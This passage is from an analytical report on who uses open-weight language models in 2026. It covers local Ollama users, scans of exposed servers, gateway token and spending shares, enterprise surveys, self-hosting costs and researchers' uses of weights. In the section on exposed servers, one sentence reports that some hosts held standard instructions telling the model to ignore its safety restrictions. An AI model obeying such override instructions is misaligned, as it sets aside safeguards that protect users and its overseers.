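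JetBrains, which makes programming software, has a more carefully designed survey but no figure for local models. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on answers from more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, and reports that 90% use coding agents at work at least weekly, including "local agents". These programs work on the developer's computer, but the models behind them usually run elsewhere. Claude Code, the most popular at 39%, normally sends its requests to Anthropic's models in the cloud. OpenCode, used by 7%, is an open-source agent that can work with either local or hosted models. Mozilla's figure of 79% of developers using open models also includes models that aren't run locally.

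The results of all these surveys depend on who chooses to answer. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are overrepresented. They may be more willing than other programmers to try new tools, which would make 3.9% too high for developers as a whole. JetBrains sets quotas for each region and adjusts the results for employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. These steps correct for known differences between respondents and other developers, but not for unmeasured ones, such as enthusiasm for AI.

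Surveys about AI have an even stronger bias. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) quotes a warning, published with a survey of 7,258 web developers, that people who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in such a survey. A poll on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, would be more biased still. Nearly everyone there is interested in local models, and someone who has just built a machine with four graphics cards is more likely to describe it than someone with an old laptop. Such a poll could show what enthusiasts own and why they run models, but not how many people do.

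Online discussions give a better idea of what stops people. For *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues labelled the topics in a random sample of 662 threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models. Access and licensing came up 137 times, most often for text models, and especially for the Llama models that Meta makes people apply for. Problems with starting and deploying a model came up 121 times, and computing resources and ways to make models smaller came up 71 times. The researchers conclude that limited memory still holds back local use and is the reason quantization is so common.

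People are more likely to post when something has gone wrong, so these numbers overstate how often users have trouble. Some of the people posting were also working on company servers rather than their own computers. Still, getting a model to run clearly takes skill or patience, which helps explain why so many of the people who run models locally seem to be programmers.

### What scans of exposed servers show

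Security researchers can also find some local users directly. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. A user can change one setting to let it accept requests from other machines, and if no router or firewall blocks them, anyone on the internet can use the model. Scanning companies look for such machines by sending requests to internet addresses and recording which ones reply as Ollama would.

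SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes the largest study of this kind. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys and found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. China had a little over 30% of them, according to The Hacker News (2026), followed by countries including the United States, Germany and France.

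Most of these machines were online only some of the time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while about 23,000 (13%) accounted for three quarters of all observations. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so the researchers may also have counted one computer as several hosts.

It's hard to tell how many of the hosts were in homes. By network type, 56% were on ordinary fixed-line networks, which include home internet providers. In a broader grouping, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Hosts on home and telecom networks stored more models than the others but were less often running one, which is consistent with people collecting models and trying them occasionally.

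The models match what the memory formula predicts for ordinary hardware. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, on 26% of hosts, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantized versions the researchers saw. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. This differs from the 2026 download figures, where Qwen was well ahead of Llama, and the reason may be that people keep old models on their machines long after those models stop being popular. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety restrictions, but the researchers could detect only instructions that servers exposed.

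Other counts differ widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 hosts identified with high confidence, many of them at cloud and hosting companies. Only 1,500 of the hosts answered a simple question. The 10,600 count probably covers a much shorter period than 293 days, which would explain most of the difference. In May 2026 the security company Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed, according to NewMaxx (2026). Cyera published the estimate while announcing a serious flaw in Ollama, and a high number makes the flaw look more important.

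Even 300,000 hosts would equal only about 3% of Ollama's claimed monthly users. Scans miss the rest because those users kept the default setting or are behind a router that blocks outside requests. The exposed machines also aren't a random sample, because people usually change the setting to reach the model from another device or share it. Scans therefore probably overrepresent servers and underrepresent laptops. The figure for China may partly reflect how people there set up their machines.

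### How many people run models locally

None of these sources gives a total, but together they allow a rough range. The number of people who knowingly run a language model on their own computer in a given month can be written as:

N = A × p × q + T

A is Ollama's monthly figure of 8.9 million, and p is the share of that figure that represents separate people, excluding servers, test systems and second computers. Of those people, q is the share who run at least one model locally rather than using only the cloud. T is the number of people who run models only with tools other than Ollama.

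For a low estimate, suppose p and q are both one half and everyone who uses another tool also uses Ollama, so T is zero. N is then about 2.2 million. For a high estimate, suppose all 8.9 million are separate people running local models, and LM Studio, llama.cpp and the other tools add the same number again. N is then about 17.8 million. This gives a range of roughly 2 to 18 million people for mid-2026.

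The Stack Overflow figure suggests a number near the bottom of this range. If 20 to 50 million people worldwide write software, 3.9% of them would be 0.8 to 2 million in 2025. Ollama's monthly figure doubled in the first half of 2026, and doubling the survey estimate too would give 1.6 to 4 million. This leaves out hobbyists who aren't programmers and programmers who use only other tools, but Stack Overflow's respondents are probably keener on new software than most developers, which would inflate the estimate. The total seems most likely to be in the middle single-digit millions.

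Both ends of the range depend heavily on Ollama's own count, and the values of p, q and T are guesses. If automated systems make up most of the 8.9 million, the true number could be below 2 million. It could be above 18 million if LM Studio or tools popular in China have far more users than assumed. The range excludes people who unknowingly run an open model inside a phone app or a photo program, and they could far outnumber everyone who has ever installed Ollama.

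## Who uses open models through hosted services

People who use an open model through a hosted service rely on the host's copy, which they can't inspect or alter, even though the weights are public. The host sets the price, decides how much to compress the model, and can log requests or cut customers off. Governments could therefore use hosts to control how people use open models.

Because several hosts can offer the same open model, a customer can switch if one raises its price or shuts down. A customer who later wants full control can download the weights. For most hosted users, though, the practical benefit is probably a low price.

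### The companies that run the models

Developers of open models often host them as well. DeepSeek has its own chatbot app and also sells access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Independent companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten mainly run models that others trained. Large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft offer both open and closed models. Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway connect customers to all of these companies.

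Competition among hosts keeps open models cheap. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 hosts for the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered the closed GPT-5. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% markup. By default it routes requests with a preference for cheaper hosts, so many customers never pick a host themselves.

Gateways publish the best comparisons of open and closed models, because both kinds of traffic pass through them.

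### Many tokens, little money

Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes monthly figures from its gateway. The first set, from May 2026, covered seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams, according to Vercel. These teams build websites and applications, and the count doesn't include the people who use their products.

*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's October figures show a share above 70% (heise online, 2026). But in August, open models accounted for only 14% of estimated spending.

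The two August shares are enough to compare prices. If t is the open models' share of tokens and s is their share of spending, the average closed token costs R times as much as the average open one:

R = ((1 − s) / (1 − t)) / (s / t)

In August, closed models accounted for 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, with open models making up the other 14% of spending and 56% of tokens. On average, a token from a closed model therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open model.

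The same formula works for earlier months with figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | At least 3 |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 |
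| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

The multiple fell in July because customers started using more expensive open models. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, both built for AI agents that work on long tasks, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending that month.

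The average price per token across the gateway fell by 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Combined with the shares in the table, this implies that the average open token became about a fifth cheaper, while the average closed token became about 5% more expensive. Customers therefore lowered their average price mainly by sending more work to cheap open models. This happened even though DeepSeek raised its list prices in mid-August, which Mozilla describes as the first increase by an open developer.

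In July, customers used open models more without abandoning closed ones. Total tokens grew by 59% that month, which implies that open tokens roughly doubled and closed tokens grew by about 43%. Much of the open models' gain was probably new work that customers would not have paid closed-model prices for.

For the token and spending shares, Vercel counts as open only the traffic of four Chinese developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It counts Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss as closed, so 56% is a minimum. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, so if large customers get discounts on closed models, the true price gap is smaller than the formula gives.

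This method also means that most of the open-model tokens Vercel counts went to the models' own developers. The customers who sent them used an open model much as they would a closed one, by paying the company that made it. The public weights may have kept the price down, but the customers didn't otherwise need them.

A large share of tokens can come from a small share of customers. In June, open models had 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production, even by a broader count that includes Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. Much of the growth came from consumer products. DeepSeek's share of personal-assistant tokens more than tripled in July. In coding, according to Vercel, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of tokens, but Anthropic received more than 80% of spending.

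Figures from other groups of customers show a later or smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated AI purchases by American businesses, based on spending by customers of the finance company Ramp, though there were signs of "at least a minor shift" towards Chinese open models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on Databricks' gateway, which thousands of enterprises use, rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

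### What people do with open models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter serves more than 5 million developers, according to *The State of AI* by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an OpenRouter investor. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, measured by tokens, were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of them, according to Mozilla. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter the same month.

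Open models have kept that lead. In the week to December 7, 2026, eight of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* came from developers that usually publish their weights. One DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than half of the top ten's total. Traffic to Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65% within the week. A swing that large suggests that a few heavy customers moved or a promotion ended, because millions of separate users would rarely switch in the same week.

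*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of what people do with these models, though it is now a year old. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, concentrating on the 13 months to November 2025. Open models' share of all tokens had reached about a third by the end of that period. Role-play made up about 52% of open-model tokens and programming another 15% to 20%, while translation, general questions and education had much smaller shares.

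OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. The researchers did not read any conversations, and the classifier processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The "role-play" label is broad, since it includes role-playing games, other fictional dialogue and anything the classifier put in its adult category.

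Some of these choices probably raised the figure for role-play. A company that handles confidential documents is less likely than a hobbyist to share its prompts for a discount, and the researchers excluded prompts that fit no category from most of their analysis. But 52% is so far ahead of every other category that role-play was almost certainly a leading use of open models on OpenRouter in 2025.

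Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models suit role-play because they often have fewer content filters and developers can adapt them to particular characters. Closed models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the end of October. Customers used Chinese open models for more technical work. Role-play made up about 33% of those models' tokens, while programming and technology together made up 39%.

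The mix has probably moved further towards programming since then. Models from the ten leading open developers processed 33.8 trillion tokens in total from November 2024 to November 2025, and DeepSeek's most popular model now processes more than twice that in a week. Greater use for fiction is unlikely to explain this much growth. Even in 2025, programming requests often had more than 20,000 tokens of input, while the average request had about 6,000. Vercel found that agents accounted for 59% of tokens on its own gateway by May 2026.

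More than half of OpenRouter's usage came from outside the United States. This figure is based on customers' billing addresses, so a company with offices in five countries may appear in only one. It also includes usage of closed models, so it is weak evidence of where users of open models live.

### How typical gateway customers are

Longpre and colleagues object that OpenRouter's user base is limited and skewed. Nagle and Yue rely on the same data but give reasons to take this objection seriously. OpenRouter's traffic was just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its customers had sought out a service for trying many models, so they were probably more open to alternatives than most. The data also exclude people who run open models on their own machines and security-conscious companies that buy closed models directly from the developer.

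Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a "representative lens" on the use of language models. All five work for OpenRouter or a16z. A service can have millions of customers who differ from most users of language models, so OpenRouter's scale doesn't make it representative.

Lambert and Brand defend the available measures because they find that the usage data they examined correlate strongly with download counts and show the same trends. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These models' shares of downloads and newly modified models also grew quickly.

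The measures differ much more for individual developers. Qwen was far ahead in downloads, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter in January 2026 with 31.1% of open-model tokens, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi with 27.2%. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero within a year, partly because the data include only the ten leading open models each month. People continued to download and modify its Llama models.

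The disagreement arises because people can run a small Qwen or Llama model themselves, whereas few can run DeepSeek's largest models without renting someone else's servers. Gateway data are good evidence that use has shifted towards Chinese models, but they don't represent all open-model users.

### Why customers kept paying for closed models

Nagle and Yue studied why so many customers paid about six times as much for closed models. They combined OpenRouter's daily token counts from May to September 2025 with prices and test scores. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. In the week of September 14, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while models from DeepSeek, the leading open developer, brought in $76,000.

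Quality did not seem to explain the difference. Weighted by use, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. In the first half of 2025 an open model took 13 weeks on average to match the best closed model's score on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

The researchers then looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open model. They calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if customers of these models switched to the better open ones. Across the whole market, the saving would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025. This estimate assumes that total spending was $35.1 billion, a figure based on a survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, and that other customers behave like OpenRouter's.

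Nagle and Yue conclude that something other than price and test scores must drive the choice. They suggest switching costs, brand loyalty or trust, reluctance to use foreign models, and a lack of information, but they could not measure how much each one matters.

Events in 2026 make some of these explanations less convincing. Changing models on a gateway was already easy in 2025, so switching itself can't have been the main obstacle for OpenRouter's customers, although a company may still have to rewrite and retest its prompts. Vercel describes a switch on its gateway as a one-line change. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by November the "half-life" of a model on Vercel's gateway was only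 six weeks.

These customers also seem to have little reluctance to use foreign models, since Chinese models produced nearly all of the growth. Banks and government agencies, which are less likely to use a gateway, may be much more reluctant.

Fifth, the tests may have missed differences that customers care about. Open models trailed by more on private tests than on public ones in 2026, and if that was already true in 2025, some of the "dominated" closed models were better than their scores suggested. Small differences in reliability can also outweigh large differences in price. Suppose a task costs $1 with a closed model and $0.13 with an open one, and a failure takes $50 of a programmer's time to fix. If the closed model fails 5% of the time and the open one 10%, the expected cost per task, including repairs, is $3.50 with the closed model and $5.13 with the open one.

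Spending on Vercel's gateway fits this explanation. Vercel reported that in June Anthropic took at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes have serious consequences. DeepSeek gained most in personal assistants, where a poor answer usually matters less. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 then won some of the more demanding work soon after their release, which suggests that many customers had been waiting for a good enough open model.

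Nagle and Yue's figure for tokens is therefore out of date, at least for gateways, and judging by the top ten on OpenRouter, the platform they studied seems to have changed too. Their finding about spending has held up better. Open models took 14% of spending on Vercel in August, well above their 4% on OpenRouter in 2025, but Anthropic alone still took 64%, according to Kitson.

By Village's measure, open models were still the best value at very few price levels by late October 2026. If customers mainly follow price and quality, open models should soon lose some of their share. OpenRouter's December rankings don't show this yet.

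### How large the hosted market is

Gateways handle only a small part of hosted use. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) collects public statements by Baseten, Fireworks and Together about how many tokens they process, to estimate the rest. The combined figures show near-exponential growth, though Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The large clouds probably also host a lot of open-model traffic, but Lambert has not seen them publish separate figures for it.

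In November, Fireworks announced that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customised for its clients. Lambert expects the company's total to be well above 100 trillion a day. The ten leading models on OpenRouter, open and closed together, processed about 21 trillion a day in early December, roughly half of what Fireworks reported for customised models alone. Fireworks has an interest in announcing large numbers, but even half its figure would show that gateway data leave out a lot of usage.

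Spending on hosted open models is harder to estimate. Nagle and Yue use three estimates of total spending on language-model inference in 2025, ranging from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. If open models accounted for 4.2% of that, as they did on OpenRouter, customers spent about $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion on hosted open models. This range could be too high, because OpenRouter's customers were unusually willing to try open models, or too low, because it leaves out private contracts with companies such as Fireworks. The 2026 figure is probably several times larger, given how quickly open models' share of spending has grown on Vercel.

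These token counts don't show how many people use the services. In late 2025 the average OpenRouter request, including the answer, had about 5,400 tokens. If people each sent ten such requests a day, 40 trillion tokens a day would serve about 740 million of them. If each person instead had a coding agent that sent 2,000 requests of 20,000 tokens a day, the same traffic would serve one million. Fireworks' clients are businesses, and many of them probably run agents, so the second figure is likely to be closer to the number of people who start the work. Each client may also have many customers who never send a request themselves.

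People who use a developer's own chatbot, such as DeepSeek's app, are missing from all of these figures because their messages go straight to the developer. Nagle and Yue leave such apps out of their study for the same reason, though they note that chatbots are a significant part of the AI economy. DeepSeek could use its account records to count the app's users in each country, but outsiders have to rely on estimates from app stores and web traffic. These users may be one of the largest groups of open-model users, and they use DeepSeek much as other people use ChatGPT.

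## Which companies, researchers and public bodies use open models

Gateway traffic measures how much open models are used, but a single company can send as many tokens as thousands of others. Surveys and spending records come closer to counting organisations. Their results vary widely. In one survey, 79% of developers use open models, while another source reports that open models account for 4% of what American companies spend on models. Much of the difference comes from differing definitions of "adoption".

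### Four meanings of "adoption"

An organisation could count as an adopter of open models because:

- it has tried one, perhaps in an afternoon's test
- it uses one somewhere, for example on a few programmers' laptops
- it runs one in production, so that customers or regular business processes depend on it
- it gives open models most of its AI work.

Suppose an insurer tests Llama, then uses Qwen in production to sort customers' emails and sends the other 95% of its tokens to Claude. A survey of ten such insurers would find 100% adoption, whether it measured testing, use or production use, but a gateway handling all their traffic would record an open-model share of 5%.

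Some companies test open models but never use them in production. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers for a mid-2025 report on the language model market. One said that their company had built early prototypes with Llama and DeepSeek but ran all its production work on closed models, which performed better. Adoption figures based on whether a company has ever tried an open model would include this one.

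Usage figures for closed models are much higher when they include testing, too. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that 44% of the large companies surveyed used Anthropic's models in production, and more than 63% used them in production or testing.

### What developers report

The highest figures for open models come from a survey of about 1,400 respondents by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData. In that survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Those three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages cover only developers who use AI models.

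Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. This is enough to reverse their lead. Let c be the share of closed-model users who have a closed model in production. If the 12-point gap applies to everyone in the survey, the shares of all respondents with each kind of model in production are:

closed = 0.71 × c

open = 0.79 × (c − 0.12)

If c is 60%, about 43% of respondents have a closed model in production and 38% have an open one. The closed figure is higher for every possible value of c, even though more of these developers use open models.

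Larger companies got closed models into production more often than smaller companies did, but size made little difference for open models. Mozilla concludes that the obstacle for open models is a lack of good tools rather than a lack of money. That is plausible, but large companies also tend to have slower security and legal reviews, which could hold back open models more than closed ones if no vendor is there to answer the reviewers' questions.

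The most common difficulty with open models that the survey's respondents reported was the cost of computing (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance and updates (24%), and the complexity of deploying, hosting or scaling a model (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough, and 12% reported no major difficulties.

Developers who had abandoned open models mentioned cost and compliance about as often as those who still used them, but were more likely to mention problems with getting a model running and keeping it running. The most common complaints are therefore not necessarily the reasons people give up. Users seem to put up with high computing costs, but constant maintenance seems to drive some of them away.

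Menlo Ventures gave more weight to quality in 2025, attributing the low use of open models partly to a lag of 9 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It also cited difficult deployment and companies' reluctance to use Chinese services. The lag has since shrunk to a few months on most measures, which may be why so few developers in Mozilla's survey complained about performance. That result also suits Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, because tooling problems are easier to fix than poor model quality.

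In South Asia, 39% of respondents were worried about security, privacy or compliance, compared with only 18% in Greater China. In North America, 21% reported no major difficulties, compared with 4% in South America. Most regional groups had about 150 to 290 people, so small differences between them mean little. Closed models were ahead of open ones only in South America and Western Europe.

### How much work companies give open models

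Developers' survey answers don't show how much of a company's work goes to open models. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, has published an index of the traffic through its gateway since November 2026. The index covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

Open models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September, and was 30.9% in early November. It levelled off while OpenAI was cutting its prices heavily, according to an analysis by the investor Tunguz that Le Monde Informatique cites. The price cuts may have stopped the growth. In Databricks' own programming tests, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 each completed 93.1% of tasks. The closed models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 89.1%, but Luna cost $0.05 per task and Opus $1.62, so a company can now save money without leaving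 OpenAI.

The 30.9% is a share of tokens, so a few heavy customers could account for much of the increase. It also covers only models that Databricks hosts, which include closed models such as Claude and GPT, and omits requests that the gateway passes to outside services. If companies sent 50 tokens to closed models elsewhere for every 100 they sent to models on Databricks, the open share of all their tokens would be about 21%. Databricks earns money from hosting open models and publishes articles that recommend them to businesses, although it also sells access to closed models.

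Databricks also reports that the share of companies on its gateway that had used only one developer's models fell from 64% in July to 28% by November 2. This is close to a measure of whether companies have ever tried another developer's models, because Databricks counts every developer whose models a company has used since July 20. A company that tested DeepSeek once in August still counts as using it in November. A company's total can rise but never fall, which guarantees some of the apparent trend. The additional developers may also be developers of closed models, and Databricks treats OpenAI's GPT and gpt-oss as the same provider, so the figure misses customers who switch from one to the other.

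Menlo Ventures has tracked companies' use of open models for longer, and until 2026 its figures were falling.

| Menlo Ventures report | Open models' share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 19% | AI workloads |
| July 2025 | 13% | AI workloads in production |
| December 2025 | 11% | Estimated spending, worked out from production use |
| November 2026 | 19% | Tokens |
| November 2026 | 4% | Spending |

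Menlo Ventures' newest report, *2026* (2026), describes the 19% of tokens as an increase from 11% a year earlier. But in the firm's previous annual report, *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) defined the 11% as an estimate of money spent. They had asked companies what share of their AI work went to each model and adjusted the answers for company size, so "usage" may have been a better label than "spending". The size of the increase is still uncertain because the label changed between reports.

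The share of spending fell from 6% to 4% over the same year, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the report. Prices explain how both changes could happen at once. The average open-model token became about a third as expensive, at $0.13 per million tokens, while closed models averaged about $0.70. The open share of spending is then:

s = (0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4.2%

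Menlo Ventures' figures for tokens, prices and spending are therefore consistent, though its total for open models may be too low. Menlo Ventures estimates about 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month, or roughly 97 trillion a day, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Lambert expects the host Fireworks AI alone to process more than that. The Fireworks figure is two months newer and may include customers that Menlo Ventures would not count as enterprises.

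Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on access to models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but also in OpenRouter, which benefits when people use more open models, so its interests are mixed. Vercel's spending figures also show Anthropic far ahead.

The 2026 survey covered about 400 American decision-makers who control more than $4 billion in AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). The average company spent about 2.5 times what it had planned, but the median company spent only 1.2 times. A few very heavy users must have pulled the average up, and they probably have a large effect on the spending shares too. If one company moved all its work to DeepSeek, the shares would hardly change, because the total includes a few companies with very large Claude bills.

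The mix of open models changed much more than their overall share. In late 2025, Chinese models made up about 10% of American companies' use of open models, and Llama was the most popular. By September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89% of spending on open models, with Kimi alone at 61%, while Llama had 7%. Comparing use with spending exaggerates the change somewhat, because Kimi costs more per token than many open models, but the change is still very large.

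Headlines in the Chinese press that 89% of the money went to Chinese AI companies were misleading, because an American company can pay an American host to run Kimi. In August, Fortune reported that Moonshot AI was asking large American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3. Even on those terms, the cloud companies would keep at least 70%.

More than a third of large companies surveyed by the venture firm a16z said they preferred closed models, and that share was growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Some of the remaining companies may have had no preference, rather than preferring open models. a16z has invested in OpenAI.

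### What the Fortune 500 figures show

Hugging Face reported in spring 2026 that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its Hub. That is more than 150 companies.

An account is weak evidence of adoption in any of the four senses. A company may open one to publish its own models, share a dataset or attract researchers, without running anyone else's model. A company with no account may still use open models heavily, because its employees can download most of them anonymously or use them through a cloud provider. So the true share of these companies that use open models could be higher or lower than 30%.

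Some people make the stronger claim that half of the Fortune 500 deploy models through Hugging Face. That claim does not appear in the spring report, and it is hard to evaluate without knowing what "deploy" means. A retailer whose website search relies on a small encoder from the Hub could reasonably count as deploying an open model, even if all its employees use ChatGPT for everything else. By that standard, the true share might be more than half.

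Hugging Face benefits from both figures, because it sells subscriptions to companies and becomes more important as they publish and use more open models. It also reports that more established companies upgraded their subscriptions during 2025. Paying for a subscription suggests more commitment than opening an account, but Hugging Face doesn't say how many companies upgraded.

### Renting and self-hosting

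Payment records give the best evidence of how many companies rent open models from hosts instead of running the models themselves. The finance company Ramp can see which of its American business customers pay "model-serving platforms", its term for services that offer many models, including open ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that, among customers that spent anything on AI, 4.5% paid such a platform in January 2026 and 5.8% in June. The share reached 6.1% in July.

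These companies spent heavily on AI. The median one spent $248 per employee in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending business, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. About 0.2% of AI-spending businesses (3.6% of 5.8%) paid a model-serving platform but neither of these two leading closed developers.

In Mozilla's survey, by contrast, 29% of developers used only open models. Both figures can be right, because Ramp's customers are American businesses, while Mozilla surveyed individual developers around the world. A developer who uses only Qwen may have colleagues who use Claude, and their company would then count as paying for both. Counting payments to hosts also leaves out anyone who runs a free model on a laptop or on the company's own servers.

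Ramp calls its measure an imperfect proxy for the use of open models. The 5.8% figure may be too high, because some customers may use the platforms only to reach closed models, or too low, because it leaves out companies that self-host.

There is much less evidence on self-hosting. Neither Ramp nor Menlo Ventures separates renters from self-hosters by industry, so the common belief that banks and hospitals run their own models rests mainly on individual cases. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses, largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Companies that rent open models also spend heavily on AI, so many may be in the same industries, but this is only a guess.

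Costs suggest that most companies should rent. Suppose that 1,000 employees each use 1 million tokens a day. At the average open-model price that Menlo Ventures reports, they would cost $130 a day in total. If a suitable server costs $24 an hour and runs all day, self-hosting costs $576, before paying anyone to maintain it. Daily use would have to reach T tokens for the two options to cost the same:

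T = 576 / 0.13 ≈ 4,400 million

This is more than four times what the 1,000 employees use, and it assumes that one server could handle that many tokens. The $24 is only an illustration, and a company that already owns idle servers would pay less. But hosts can keep their machines busy with requests from many customers, while a company's own server may sit idle at night.

Companies that self-host therefore probably do so mainly to control their data and models, though this reason may be weaker than it was. Mozilla says that security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and promises not to retain data are now standard in closed services. A hospital can get all of these without running a server, although it still has to trust the provider.

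Companies that customise open models also tend to rely on outside partners. Menlo Ventures found that 10% of AI developers trained existing models further in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of those used an outside partner. According to Fortune, Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had adapted from Qwen. The company therefore uses an adapted open model in production, but for one kind of work. A model described as "in-house" may also run on another company's servers.

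### What researchers need weights for

Some researchers have to use open models because a hosted service can't give them what they need. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined what scientists do with model weights.

The study covered eight families of open language models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to Meta's Llama 3 of 2024, that were popular on the Hub and appeared repeatedly on a ranking of open models. For each family, it reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract, 516 different papers in all. It then examined the full text of the promising ones and kept the 242 in which researchers had done something that required the weights, with a quotation from each paper as proof. The total is 258 if papers that used two families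 count twice.

Miller and colleagues sorted what the researchers had done into seven categories. One paper could fall into several.

| Use | What it involves | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studying the parameters and calculations inside a model | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or less precise so that it needs less computing | 27% |
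| Other modification | Changing a model in some other way, for example to make it more efficient | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Expanding a model's general knowledge with a large amount of new text | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models, or connecting a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measuring how models run on different processors | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In 135 of them, scientists had used the models, almost always just by sending prompts and studying the answers. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune a model through their service but reveal little about how the training works. The researchers had to search separately for papers that used this option, and found eight.

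Researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. One of them did better than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Another team used a model's internal calculations to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. This method would not have worked with access only to the model's answers.

Open weights also let scientists repeat experiments. A scientist who has saved a copy of Llama 2 can keep using it for years, but when a company withdraws a version of a closed model, nobody can check a result that depended on it.

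Nearly 90% of the papers had an author at an academic institution, about half had one at a company, and about 35% had both. American organisations contributed to 64% of the papers and Chinese ones to 38%. The academic share is high partly because universities publish more of their work than companies do. Most of the papers were in computer science and AI, with some applications to medicine, biology and chemistry, so the study provides little evidence about historians or economists who use open models.

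The study cannot show what share of researchers prefer open models either. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only sent prompts to open models, since closed models allow this too. They also selected papers that name a model prominently, which AI researchers do more often than people in other fields, such as doctors who use a model to sort medical records. The study does establish that a large body of influential work, including most of the research it found on the internal workings of language models, would have been impossible or much harder with closed models alone.

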